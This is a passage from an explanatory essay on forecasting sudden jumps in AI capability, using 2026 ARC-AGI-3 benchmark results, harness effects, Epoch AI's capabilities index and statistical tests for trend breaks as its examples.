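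In 2011, a forecaster tracking neural networks' accuracy on small pictures could have made only a much rougher forecast of their accuracy on photographs, because no law of physics linked the two. AI forecasters today are in a similar position. They can measure training compute and partial skills well in advance, but they often don't know how much of either a dangerous task requires.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

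The steepest recent climb on a well-known AI test is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve every game. At launch, no leading AI model reached 1%, and less than six months later the best score under the foundation's standard conditions was 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

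The launch figure in the table is from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the July results are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The last two columns give each gain as doublings of the score and as halvings of the distance to 100%.

| Best model | 2026 | Score | Gain in points | Doublings of score | Halvings of shortfall |
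|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | March | 0.5% | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% | 7.3 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.2% | 22.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The choice of scale matters even more here than it did in 2012. Each gain was larger than the last when measured in points or in halvings of the shortfall from a perfect score, but smaller when measured in doublings of the score. Applying AI Impacts' formula to the period from the launch to Opus 5 on 24 July gives a rate of about 7.5 points a month, which puts Astra three months ahead of the trend. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the score, is a common scale for percentages because it allows for the difficulty of moving a score near 0% or 100%. On that scale, Astra came about four days later than the trend predicted.

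GPT-5.6 Sol was a bigger surprise than Astra. Alberto points out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's previous model had scored 0.43% about three months earlier, and that the record before Sol was 1.5%. In percentage points, Sol could have been nearly two years ahead of a line through the launch score and that record. The slope of that line means very little, though, because it would rest on two results a few months apart, both close to zero.

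The scoring rule also steepens the curve. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a level's score is found by dividing the human number of actions by the AI's number and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 1. The human number comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needs four times as many actions as that person scores 6%, and halving its number of actions quadruples the score to 25%. This resembles the strict metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, but the rule is meant to give little credit to programs that try everything until something works.

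### Software around the model

A model plays these games through a harness, the software that shows it the grid, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. The standard harness lets the model keep notes from one move to the next. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with the second harness on the same day that ARC Prize reported 62.7% with the standard one.

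Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this, and gives 62.7% as the proper figure to compare with 7.8%. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still eightfold.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already shown how much the harness matters. With the new settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%. Zeng and colleagues went further and had existing models write each game's rules as a small program, test it against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They report about 99% on the public games without changing the models' weights. ARC Prize has not verified that figure, and when a game went badly, the researchers reran it with a stronger model and kept the better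 result.

Some harnesses help only with games their designers already know. In one test, Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, therefore rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings open to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

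Some evidence suggests that part of the rise is specific to ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nobody outside the company knows whether it did. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 roughly tied with two other leading models and improved on Opus 4.8 much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. ARC Prize credits the higher ARC-AGI-3 score to stronger logical reasoning, and both explanations may be partly right.

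### Epoch AI's index and how to test for a break

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts the usual rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Astra was therefore at most about two months ahead of the index's trend, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to more than 50%.

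The index does show a change of pace. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The earlier rate must have been about 8. To test for such a break, an analyst compares a single straight line with one that can bend at some date $\tau$:

$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t-\tau).$$

Here $y$ is the best score at time $t$, the slope before the bend is $b$, and the slope after it is $b+c$. To look for a jump as well, the analyst adds a constant to every predicted score from $\tau$ onwards. The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because the two are identical when $c$ is zero, so a better fit is evidence of a bend only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

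An apparent bend in a trend can arise by chance, because the analyst tries many possible dates and keeps the one that fits best. An ordinary significance test is valid only if the date was fixed beforehand, so using one here will find too many breaks. To correct for this, the analyst can generate thousands of artificial series with the same scatter and no bend, search each for its best-looking bend, and count how many look as convincing as the real one. If the real series tracks the best score to date, which can never get worse, the artificial series should do the same.

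Results that come in after the analysis are a better check. Epoch AI found the break using data up to December 2025. In the thirteen months between GPT-5 and Astra, the index rose by 17 points. It would have risen by about 8.5 at the old rate and about 16 at the new one. Eight of those months came after the original data ended.

A composite index rises more smoothly than scores on the individual tests it combines, because sudden gains on different tests seldom coincide. This makes it a good guide to the general pace of AI, but not to any single ability. A government worried about one dangerous skill needs a test of that skill, and scores on that test may climb as abruptly as those on ARC-AGI-3.

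### Judging a claimed jump

1. Choose the metric, the scale and the size of advance that would count before the result is known. Work out how far ahead of the trend a perfect score would be. On ARC-AGI-3 it would have been only eight months, measured in points, so a threshold of ten years would have ruled out a jump in advance.

2. Collect a long baseline on the same test items, and extrapolate a range rather than a single number. Two earlier results give a slope, but it takes at least a third to show how far results normally stray from it. Include promising methods that nobody has entered yet, as neural networks were in 2011.

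3. Account for the inputs. For current models these include not only training compute and data but also the harness and the amount of reasoning, since Astra's score in the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. If spending explains the advance, ask whether it can rise as much again. Christiano noted in 2021 that spending a hundred times more is easy when the total is a million dollars and very hard when it is ten billion.

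4. Test the same system on other tasks, including private ones that its developers could not have prepared for. A gain that appears on only one benchmark may be real, but it supports a forecast about that kind of task and little else.

5. Measure again later, and compare the new results with the old trend line. After a jump with no change of pace, the lead over that line stays about the same from year to year. If the pace has changed, the lead keeps growing.
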